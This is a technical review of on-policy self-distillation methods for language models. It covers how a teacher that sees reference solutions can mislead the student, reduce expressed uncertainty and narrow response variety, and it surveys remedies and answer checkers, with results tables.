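The teacher sees the student's complete response and outputs its last bit at every position. When the teacher generates its own response, all the bits match, so it succeeds every time. But suppose it is scoring a student response that begins 0, 1, 1. It predicts that the next bit will equal the last bit, with probability 1. The last bit is a coin flip that doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so the teacher's average prediction is 0.5 for each value, which is exactly what the student already predicts.

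The divergence between teacher and student is log 2, or about 0.69, at every position, and all of it comes from the hidden bit. Each response pushes the student towards 0 or 1, and over many responses the pushes cancel. A student that repeated its own first bit would always succeed, but the teacher's targets contain no information about that strategy.

This example is extreme, because ordinary OPSD does not show the teacher the rest of the student's response. It still proves that a teacher's own success rate guarantees nothing about its student.

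### Students that cite a solution they never saw

The average prediction keeps what the informed teachers have in common. Some of that may be good mathematics, but some is behaviour that makes sense only when a solution is in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues saw this after they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, with OPSD. In one response, the student checked whether a sample mean was close enough to the population mean, then wrote that "the reference solution" gave a different answer and began rechecking its work, although its prompt contained no solution. Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly and then stayed near its starting level. When a separate teacher saw only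 the problem, the divergence kept falling.

Yang and colleagues attribute both the references and the decline to the information gap. Early in training, the student is far from the average prediction, and most of each update moves it closer. Once the student is near the average, only the part of each update that depends on the particular solution remains. These parts cancel on average, but training applies them one batch at a time, and Yang and colleagues argue that they accumulate and lead the student to memorize links between problems and solutions.

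This may account for the late decline, but it is a weak explanation for the phrase. Every informed teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, which makes it more likely to mention one. Averaging over the teachers does not remove the mention, so even a student that matched the average perfectly would cite a solution it was never given.

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which wrote phrases such as "the given solution" on AIME 2025. They also compared how well the teacher solved 725 competition problems with how well its students did on AIME 2025.

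| Teacher's extra information | Problems the teacher solved within 8 attempts | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 554 | 66% |
| Full solution | 695 | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 721 | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 719 | 63% |

All three kinds of information made the teacher much better at the problems but made the student worse on the exam. To see what the teacher would write at the points where it disagreed most with the student, Du and colleagues let it continue from those points for up to 16 tokens. They counted 64 continuations with signs of a correction, such as "Wait", and 507 that explicitly mentioned the privileged information. The teacher's prompt in this test contained a graph of the solution's steps, which many continuations called "the private reasoning DAG". A teacher given an ordinary solution might mention it less often.

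### Fewer second thoughts

A model that can see the solution has little reason to express uncertainty. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* using ten words that often signal uncertainty: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, 100 difficult mathematics problems with different amounts of help.

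| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

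Words expressing doubt became rarer even relative to the length of the response. To test whether this matters for a student, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 it had written without it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2% with the first set and to 51.0% with the second. But the responses written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so the test cannot separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working.

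In a related experiment, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four did worse on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50% to 30%, but two of the other drops were only two problems out of 30.

Kim and colleagues then trained the DeepSeek model with SDPO on a large set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by about 40% when the teacher's prompt included the full solution, and by less when it included only the final write-up. GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, and the model used a few more uncertainty words. SDPO does raise accuracy in chemistry, while also shortening responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the tasks. They argue that confident shortcuts work when the test questions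 resemble the training questions, but fail on unfamiliar problems where the model needs to notice its mistakes.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the solution in the prompt is responsible. They applied OPSD to five models that reason at length, with thinking on for both teacher and student, and tested them on three mathematics competitions. All five lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Training rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens while test responses could run to 38,912, so the short rollouts might have caused the loss. Kaur and colleagues therefore trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under the same limit with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when this teacher saw only the problem, and fell to 35.0% when it also saw the solution. With OPSD, accuracy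 fell to 30.8%.

The harm appears mainly when the model is allowed long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, models trained with OPSD did as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they matched the originals or did worse, because their responses had become shorter and they gained less from the higher limit. A teacher that saw only the final answer caused less shortening and less harm.

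Kaur and colleagues trace this to "forks", positions where the most probable token has a probability below 0.25 and the reasoning could go several ways. Adding the full solution to a thinking model's prompt cut the median share of forks from about 8.3% of positions to 3.5%. For a model tuned to answer directly, the share stayed near 6%. Where the student reconsidered its work, a teacher without the solution supported words such as "wait", but a teacher with it penalized them. The trained students used fewer such words, even after an adjustment for length.

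In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence against a simple version of the claim that losing these words causes the loss of accuracy. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and switched off the teacher's feedback at some positions, chosen by how uncertain the student was there.

| Training | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
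|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 38.1% |
| OPSD | 7.9 | 33.9% |
| OPSD without feedback on the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 9.8 | 31.4% |
| OPSD without feedback on the most uncertain 50% | 10.7 | 33.9% |
| OPSD without feedback on the least uncertain 50% | 7.6 | 31.9% |

Feedback at uncertain positions clearly removes the words. But the model that kept all of these words was no more accurate than one trained with ordinary OPSD. Peng and colleagues suggest that it missed useful corrections at the same positions. The accuracy figures come from a single exam of 30 problems. Robert and Qader point out that two random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points on this exam.

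Counts of words such as "Wait" can also mislead. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that the count collapsed in Qwen3-8B during OPSD. In a DeepSeek model, occurrences of "Wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 while the other counted words declined, and accuracy still suffered. They interpret the increase as empty repetition.

### Copying the form of the reference

A reference solution also has its own notation, order of steps and writing style, which the student can copy. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), one task has answers in base 9. When the teacher saw the full reference response and stayed frozen, 7% of the trained student's calculations were in base 9. When the teacher's weights followed the student's, the share rose to between 20% and 100%, depending on how quickly they followed. The student did not use base 9 when the teacher saw only the final answer,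 so it had picked up the format from the full response in the teacher's prompt. Such copying is not always harmful, and here the student also improved on the task.

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, found that swapping one correct reference for another substantially changed the teacher's probabilities. Their method shows the teacher different parts of the reference and trains the student on the average of the resulting predictions. Training with forward KL on many random views would lead to the same average, so averaging mainly reduces how much the student's target varies from one view to the next. They report consistent gains over OPSD in mathematics and science.

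### Letting the reward choose the direction

Yang and colleagues' remedy, RLSD, drops imitation and lets the teacher adjust only the size of GRPO's updates. If A is the rollout's GRPO advantage, the token y_t gets

A_t = A · [ 1 − λ + λ · clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.2) ]

where w_t is p_T(y_t)/p_S(y_t) if A is positive and p_S(y_t)/p_T(y_t) if A is negative. The clip function replaces any value outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit, and λ sets the teacher's influence.

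In the derivative example, the teacher and student disagree about the wrong token 5 and the correct token 2 by enough for both ratios to reach the limits. With λ = 0.5 and the advantages from the earlier GRPO example, the two tokens would get these values:

| Token | In a successful rollout (A = +1.7) | In a failed rollout (A = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.53 | −0.66 |
| 2 | +1.87 | −0.54 |

The correct token gets more credit for a success and less blame for a failure, but the sign of the update stays the same. A phrase like "the reference solution" can therefore become more common only if it appears in rollouts that succeed, however much probability the teacher assigns to it.

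Yang and colleagues tested RLSD on five sets of questions about images. It averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% for the original model. RLSD needed only final answers, while OPSD used solutions from a much larger model.

It is hard to see how the teacher could explain RLSD's 2.3-point lead over GRPO. In these runs, λ started at 0.5 and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. By the formula, the teacher could change an update by at most 10% at the start and had no influence during the last 150 steps. The method's safety is easier to explain, because RLSD is ordinary GRPO once λ reaches zero. RLSD also fell slightly behind GRPO in tests by He and colleagues, which suggests that its advantage may not carry over to other settings.

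### Discounting what the solution alone predicts

Purified OPSD keeps the imitation but changes its target. Shen and colleagues add a solution-only teacher, which is the same model with the solution and the student's text in its prompt but without the problem. Anything it predicts as well as the full teacher does must come from the solution, so they discount it. The new target is

p*(v) ∝ p_0(v) · [ p_T(v) / p_R(v) ]^(1/β)

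where p_0 is the original model with only the problem, p_T is the usual informed teacher and p_R is the solution-only teacher. A larger β keeps the target closer to the original model. If the solution-only teacher's probabilities in the derivative example were as in the third row below, β = 1 would give the target in the last row.

| | 5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, problem only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
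| Informed teacher | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Solution-only teacher | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Purified target | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

The target still favours 2, but less strongly than the informed teacher does. If the solution-only teacher's probabilities had matched the informed teacher's exactly, the target would have been the original model's own prediction. The student would then have learned nothing, even though 2 is correct. So the method removes some useful guidance along with the copying.

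Shen and colleagues justify the method by splitting the token score into a "reference-induced" part, log p_R − log p_S, and a "transferable" part, log p_T − log p_R. In their measurements, the reference-induced part was larger than the whole score and the transferable part often opposed it, which they take as proof that OPSD trains the student to memorize solutions. But p_R comes from a teacher that is given the solution without the problem, so the reference-induced part combines the effect of adding the solution with the effect of removing the problem. Even if the solution had no effect on the teacher, the two parts would still be large and would cancel exactly, because the first removes the problem and the second restores it.

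The results are stronger than this diagnosis. In Qiu and Agarwal's comparison on Qwen3 models, Purified OPSD finished 0.74 to 1.86 points above the starting model after 100 steps, while standard OPSD finished 1.92 to 3.57 points below it. The two methods normally use different divergences, so Qiu and Agarwal repeated the comparison on an OLMo model with forward KL for both. The purified target scored higher with all three random seeds. It also beat standard OPSD on two sets of programming problems, by 4.45 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 6.57 on CodeContests. Part of the advantage probably comes from anchoring the target to the original model, which limits how far the student can drift. Anchoring alone would not lift the student above its starting point, so these runs are among the better evidence that a solution can help. Purified OPSD needs three passes through the frozen model at each step,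 and standard OPSD needs one.

Two other methods directly preserve the student's tendency to reconsider. Peng and colleagues blend the teacher's prediction with the original model's at uncertain positions where the teacher strongly opposes the student's token, and gain up to 4.1 points over OPSD. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) alter the teacher's internal activations while it scores the student's output. One adjustment makes the teacher less likely to mention the reference, and another makes it more likely to reconsider. They report that the student again mentions a reference and reconsiders as often as the original model, and that it is more accurate than a student trained with OPSD.

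### How much to show the teacher

If a full solution causes the trouble, a developer can show the teacher an outline of the solution's structure instead. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that introduced OPSD, takes this approach. Its outline lists the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of steps. For each step, it records the operation, the conditions that allow it, what it changes and the result. It leaves out the final answer and much of the solution's wording and arithmetic.

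| Average over three competitions | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| OPSD with full solutions | 41.1% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| OPSD with outlines | 43.1% | 64.3% | 65.4% |

Training with the outlines scores 1.8 to 2.6 points higher, with three runs per method. Each average combines the best checkpoint for each competition, as in the original OPSD results. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote the outlines, so some of the benefit may come from its rewriting. Xuyang Zhao and colleagues also report that part of the gains came from using relevant outlines, whereas Ichihara and colleagues found that unrelated full solutions worked as well as the right ones.

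Hiding details is not enough by itself, since Du and colleagues' students did as badly with plans as with full solutions. Their own method adjusts the amount to the student's progress. It breaks a solution into checkpoints, works out which ones the student's attempt has reached, and shows the teacher those plus the next ones that have become reachable. Where teacher and student strongly disagree, the teacher writes a short continuation and the student's surprise at it, L, sets the weight of the feedback:

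w = (L/β) · exp(1 − L/β)

L is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the continuation's tokens. The weight is 1 when L equals β, about 0.2 when L is four times β, and zero when L is zero, meaning the student predicts the continuation with certainty. The idea is that the student learns nothing from a predictable continuation, while a very surprising one probably depends on the hidden solution. In an audit of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of those with L of at least 4 showed leakage. The full method solved 72.5% of problems from four competitions within eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than OPSD.

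PAST instead shows the teacher more, adding the student's complete attempt to the reference solution. It also trains the teacher to leave the student's predictions unchanged when the attempt succeeded and, when it failed, to find successful continuations close to what the student might write. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PAST averaged 48.4% on three competitions, compared with 42.8% for OPSD and 38.6% before training. Showing the attempt without training the teacher added only 0.6 points to OPSD, and training the teacher without showing the attempt added 0.1. The student used thinking mode, including during training. Kaur and colleagues and Peng and colleagues saw OPSD reduce accuracy in that mode, so the OPSD baseline is unusually strong here. A single run at 4 billion parameters gained 0.8 points.

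### Predicting which information will help

Training a model on every option to test it takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that takes less. They trained three Qwen3 students with 16 kinds of privileged information on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), tasks across everyday apps (AppWorld) and customer service for a shop (τ²-retail). The information ranged from a stronger model's full record of a successful attempt to summaries, checklists and lists of reusable skills. They then checked how well three measurements available before training predicted the ranking of the trained students.

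| Measurement | Rank correlation with results after training |
|---|---|
| How much the information raises the teacher's own success rate | −0.56 to +0.96 |
| Average size of the token scores, ignoring their sign | −0.84 to +0.95 |
| How much more the teacher lowers the student's tokens at errors than elsewhere | +0.10 to +0.94 |

Each range covers nine pairings of student and task. The teacher's own success rate was a good guide on AppWorld, but not on ALFWorld or in customer service. On ALFWorld, the teacher could copy the last action from the record without doing the work that led up to it. In customer service, it could read off an answer without updating the shop's database. In both cases, as in the coin-flip example, the teacher can succeed by means that the student can't use.

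The size of the token scores predicted results well in eight of nine pairings. It failed badly for the thinking model in customer service, where a large shift probably overwrote skills the model already had.

For the last measurement, a judge model marks the faulty steps in failed attempts. At each faulty step, Zou and colleagues take the tokens that the teacher considers less probable than the student does, and average the gap in log-probability. They then subtract the same average taken over all the student's attempts at that step of that task. This was the only measurement with a positive correlation in every pairing, though a correlation of 0.10 is of little use. The measurement also needs a judge that can find errors, and each correlation rests on at most 16 kinds of information.

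The kinds of information that worked best differed from those in the mathematics studies. Full records of successful attempts usually beat hints, and students tuned to answer directly gained more when the records included what the environment returned after each action. For the thinking model, adding the stronger model's reasoning to such records lowered performance on ALFWorld and AppWorld. In customer service, adding either the environment's responses or the reasoning lowered its performance. Among the hints, lists of skills with an analysis of mistakes generally worked best. For the smaller direct-answer student, hints from one strong model beat those from another by as much as 36 points on ALFWorld, while scores with full records from the same two models differed by at most 3.2 points.

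## What happens when a task has several good answers?

Factoring and completing the square give the same solutions to a quadratic equation, so one reference answer is enough to check the student's answer, whichever method it used. Other tasks have several good answers, or an answer that depends on what the user meant, and a single reference answer causes a different problem in each case.

| Kind of task | Example prompt | Stored reference | Effect of the reference |
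|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, several routes | Solve x² − 6x + 5 = 0 | x = 1 and x = 5, by factoring | Identifies the right answer but favours factoring |
| Several equally good answers | Name a prime number between 20 and 40 | 29 | Makes 23, 31 and 37 count as wrong |
| Ambiguous prompt | Write 03/04/2026 in words | 3 April 2026 | Settles a question that the prompt leaves open |
| Disputed quality | Write a short poem about rain | One rhyming poem | Turns one person's taste into the standard |

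For the equation, a program can safely check the final answer against the reference, but the teacher also scores the student's steps, and that causes the problem. For the prime number, comparing the answer with the reference also fails, although a program could test whether the student's number is prime and in range. The date has one right answer for each user, but the prompt doesn't reveal which, though most Americans would mean March 4. Experts can agree on what the poem prompt asks for and still disagree about which poem is better.

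A reference may also have little effect on the scores in long, open-ended responses. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) attributes this to the large number of valid responses, since the reference is only one of them and is usually very different from what the student wrote.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose the student starts solving the equation by factoring (route A) or by completing the square (route B), with a probability of 0.5 for each, and succeeds equally often with both. As in the earlier example, a teacher given a factoring solution assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The token score is then log(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, for A and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for B. B gets a large penalty only because the solution in the dataset uses A, whereas an outcome reward would treat the two routes alike.

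A teacher shown a B solution would give the reverse probabilities, so averaging the two teachers returns each route to 0.5. Both scores are then zero, so the penalty disappears.

This depends on the references being balanced. If four fifths of them use A, the teacher's average probability for A is 0.74. The teacher may also follow a familiar route more closely than an unfamiliar one. If seeing a B solution lowers the teacher's probability for A only to 0.3, the average over the two kinds of reference is 0.6, and A gains even when there are equal numbers of each.

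Averaging also works less well after the student has chosen a method. Suppose the student has begun to factor. The teacher with the A solution gives the next factoring step a probability of 0.95, while the teacher with the B solution gives it 0.4 because it assigns more probability to a change of method. The plain average is 0.68, which keeps pushing the student towards the method it did not choose. Weighting each teacher by how well it predicted the student's opening would give 0.90.

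### Swapping one correct reference for another

Saadi and Wang tested how much the choice of reference matters on 500 problems from DeepMath-103K, a dataset with three verified solutions to each problem. Qwen3-8B wrote one response per problem without help. The teacher then predicted the next token at 20 points in each response, once with one correct solution in its prompt and once with another.

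They compared the two predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and at most log 2, or 0.69. For the A and B teachers above, it would be 0.37. At one position they illustrate, the teacher's two lists of its five most probable tokens shared only one token. The divergence also depends on notation, wording and the order of steps, so it can be high even when the two solutions use the same method.

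Monte Carlo Privileged Distillation (MCPD) averages the teacher's predictions over four copies of a reference, each with a random share of its tokens hidden (30% for Qwen3 models and 40% for a DeepSeek model). On 80.4% of the problems, swapping the reference changed this average less than it changed the ordinary teacher's prediction. That percentage does not measure how much smaller the change was. The averaged predictions were about as confident as the ordinary ones, so the improvement did not come from making them vaguer.

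| Average over three competitions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 63.6% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| MCPD | 64.8% | 66.1% | 69.6% | 41.2% |

The gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points are consistent but amount to at most about one problem in 90. The OPSD figures for the 4B and 8B models are identical to the best-checkpoint averages that Zhao and colleagues published, so they may not come from new runs. On the DeepSeek model, a single masked copy reached 40.3%, which suggests averaging matters more than hiding tokens. MCPD also scored higher than OPSD on science questions, 50.9% to 49.7%.

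However, all four copies come from one reference. Copies of a factoring solution still use factoring when 30% of their tokens are missing, and none of them supports completing the square. MCPD can reduce the influence of a reference's wording, but it cannot add a method that the reference doesn't contain.

### Why common routes become more common

In SDPO, the reference shown to the teacher can be one of the student's own successful rollouts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) showed why this favours methods the student already uses often. If the student uses method A more often than method B, more of its successful rollouts use A, and a teacher shown one of those rollouts favours A.

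They derived the policy that this kind of training aims for, using reverse KL and a penalty for moving away from the original model. For two equally correct responses, A and B, the ratio of their probabilities becomes

p*(A) / p*(B) = [ p_0(A) / p_0(B) ] · exp( E[ i(A) − i(B) ] / (1 + β) )

Here p_0 is the original model, β is the strength of the penalty, and i is how much a demonstration raises a response's log-probability, averaged over the correct demonstrations that the teacher might see. With an outcome reward and the same kind of penalty, there is no exponential factor, so the ratio stays the same as in the original model.

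A small change to the two-route example shows how the effect builds up. The student now starts with a probability of 0.6 for route A, and a demonstration multiplies the odds of the route it uses by nine, as the reference did before. In each round, the student fully matches the teachers' combined target, and then the teacher takes on the student's new probabilities.

| Probability of A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
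|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Forward KL | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With reverse KL, a slight preference for one of two equally good routes becomes nearly total in three rounds. Forward KL also strengthens the preference, but much more slowly. This agrees with the chemistry experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), where entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, collapsed under reverse KL. As long as entropy did not collapse, the choice of divergence and similar settings changed performance by only a few points.

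### Measurements of lost variety

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, can reveal lost variety. Pass@1 is average accuracy. If pass@1 rises while pass@16 falls, the model succeeds more often on some problems but no longer solves others even once in 16 attempts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO-style self-distillation on multiple-choice questions in four sciences, with three runs per method.

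| | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

The self-distilled models were more accurate on average but solved fewer questions within 16 attempts. Robert and Qader quote the Qwen figures as a change from before to after training, but the table compares two training methods, so it doesn't show how either changed the original model. Pass@16 is also a poor measure of variety on multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the correct answer 99% of the time, so a higher score may reflect inconsistent guessing.

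A second experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoids this problem by using a task with several correct answers. The prompt describes a graph in which chains of nodes lead from a starting point, and each chain contains one kind of thing, such as birds or fruit. The model must write a path to a target, and paths through different chains are equally valid. In the training graphs, some of these paths are shorter and easier than others.

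Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs and counted how many kinds of things appeared in 64 responses to each test prompt. Self-distillation produced the fewest kinds, GRPO produced more, and adding a reward for using different chains increased the number substantially. In a harder test, they removed a link from the chains leading to one of two targets, so a model needed to know other routes. The self-distilled models solved almost none of these graphs.

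These experiments also tested two versions of the remedy from the two-route example. On the science questions, averaging the losses from three teachers, each with a different correct demonstration, left pass@16 almost unchanged. This isn't very surprising, because all three demonstrations came from the student's own successes, where common routes were already over-represented. On the graphs, Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead used sets of demonstrations from other models, some more diverse than others. Students trained on the most diverse set still used few kinds of chain. Balanced references therefore aren't always enough, perhaps because demonstrations affect the teacher more when they show routes to which it already gives high probability.

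Other measurements support this, with qualifications. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's responses were generally more alike in wording after training with SDPO than with GRPO, especially in biology. Kim and colleagues found a gap in pass@16 between GRPO and SDPO on mathematics, which was larger for the DeepSeek model than for Qwen3-8B and larger on the harder of two competitions. But this pattern may occur even without a correct reference. When Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher solutions to unrelated problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy rose while its pass@12 fell slightly.

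Pass@k also doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve a problem. A problem that the model always solves in the same way scores as well as one it solves in five ways. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes counting the distinct strategies among the correct responses in a sample of k. Entropy can't replace this count. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16.

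Training with outcome rewards can also reduce variety. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) collected 32 correct responses to each of 27 competition problems and found an average of 1.86 strategies per problem before training and 1.74 after GRPO. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model also used fewer routes after reinforcement learning, although some of those routes had not appeared in the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

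*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) provides the best evidence against blaming the single reference solution for a loss of variety. It uses Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, often with several possible solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on one solution per puzzle covered 47.1% of the known solutions to new puzzles. After long training with outcome rewards, the same starting model covered 26.8%. A training set with one solution per puzzle can still be varied if different puzzles illustrate different approaches. However, the fine-tuning was ordinary imitation, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an informed teacher used the same solutions.

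### Checkers that reject valid answers

Even when a problem has only one answer, the student may write it in a form that the checking program doesn't recognize. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer problems from a large mathematics dataset, and collected 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5% of these responses correct. The researchers checked 200 of the responses that both models had accepted by hand, and all but one were correct. The abstract gives the 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it applies only to the rejected ones.

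The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the student's answer or the reference. Formatting came next, then differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The checker's settings also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the reference. The survey also reports that rule-based checkers accept, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

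In GRPO, wrongly rejecting a response can do more harm than withholding its reward. If two of eight rollouts are correct, one ending in "1/2" and the other in "0.5", and the checker accepts only the first, the advantages are +2.65 for the first and −0.38 for the second. The second rollout gets the same penalty as the six wrong ones. If the checker rejects both, the group provides no training signal. Xu and colleagues found that at one point in training, the checker accepted no rollouts for about 50% of problems, when only about 35% had no correct rollout. OPSD doesn't run a checker, but a reference that ends in "1/2" can still lower the teacher's probability for "0.5".

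Xu and colleagues' solution was TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks each response the checker has rejected. On 250 problems with answers that are hard to check, Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.7% after training with TinyV and 58.6% without it. Its average over four sets of problems, including this one, was 54.5% with TinyV and 51.8% without it, and nearly all of that difference came from this set. The benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because they chose training problems on which the checker was known to reject correct answers.

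TinyV compares the student's answer with the reference, so it can accept "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". It wouldn't help when a task has more than one correct prime and the student answers 31 but the reference is 29, because 31 is correct but not equivalent to 29.

### Why an ambiguous prompt is worse than a hard one

A student that fails a hard problem may still reach the answer with more training or a longer response, because the prompt contains everything it needs. But the prompt "Write 03/04/2026 in words" doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. If 70% of users put the day first, a student that always does the same is right 70% of the time, and it can't do better without asking. A student that copies the mixture in the references, putting the day first in 70% of its answers, is right only 58% of the time.

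Robert and Qader draw a similar distinction from robotics. They argue that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees at test time. In a driving experiment they cite, the teacher saw the exact layout of the scene and the student had only a camera, but the student could still learn from the teacher because the camera image also showed the layout. By contrast, a student cannot reconstruct the intended date format from what it sees.

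The best response may be a question, such as "Is that 3 April or 4 March?" A teacher that has seen the answer has little reason to ask it. In this example, the student asks a fifth of the time:

| Probability of each response | 3 April | 4 March | A question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Teacher shown "3 April" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Teacher shown "4 March" | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
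| Average of the two teachers | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Averaging removes the bias between the dates, as it did for the two routes. But both teachers have seen an answer, so both discourage the question. Its score is log(0.02/0.20), or −2.30. Training on the average produces a student that guesses and is wrong half the time. Outcome rewards also discourage the question if a program compares the response with a stored date, because a question contains no final answer to match.

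This follows from how the scores work, and the probabilities in the table are illustrative. The closest experimental evidence comes from mathematics, where Kim et al. and Kaur et al. measured a loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe". To preserve the question, a developer would have to store it as a good response to the prompt, or let the user reply and reward the final result.

### Better and worse answers

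Averaging over references requires several references for each problem. They are easiest to collect in mathematics, because a program can check each new solution, but mathematics is also where having several matters least. For a letter or a travel plan, someone has to decide whether each new reference is good enough.

Even a large collection of answers doesn't include a ranking of them. If a dataset contains an excellent letter of condolence and an adequate one, a teacher shown either letter will favour text like it, and a plain average gives both equal weight. A developer could give the better letter more weight, but only by knowing how much better it is. The weights also wouldn't show whether a new letter, unlike either one, is better or worse than both.

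When informed people disagree, as they do about poems, the weights also depend on whom the developer asks. If 60% of readers prefer rhyme, weighting the references by votes moves the student towards rhyme, even for the other 40%.

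## How can a response be scored when there is no reference answer?

When a task has no reference answer, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers use a model to score the response itself. They can't grade a new letter by comparing it with a stored one, because the two may be good in different ways. The model's score can replace the 1 or 0 that GRPO uses as a reward. Developers can also use scores to select the responses that the student will imitate, or to rank two responses as a preference pair, so that training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

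| Signal | What it learns from | What it takes in | What it gives | Usual role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons between responses | Prompt and response | A number for quality | Reward |
| Learned verifier | Responses marked right or wrong, or only instructions | Problem and response | A probability or a verdict | Reward or filter |
| Process reward model | Steps marked right or wrong | Problem and partial solution | A number for each step | Reward |
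| Implicit reward model | Comparisons or outcomes | Prompt and response | A log-ratio for each token | Reward, or training on preference pairs |
| Preference judge | Instructions, sometimes with a rubric | Prompt and one or two responses | A choice or a grade | Preference pair or reward |
| Majority vote | Nothing | Several answers to one problem | The most common answer | Reward |
| Reference likelihood | Nothing | Problem, student's reasoning and reference | A probability | Reward |

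### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices that raters make:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B)])

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Training minimizes −log P for the choice the rater made, which raises that response's score relative to the other's.

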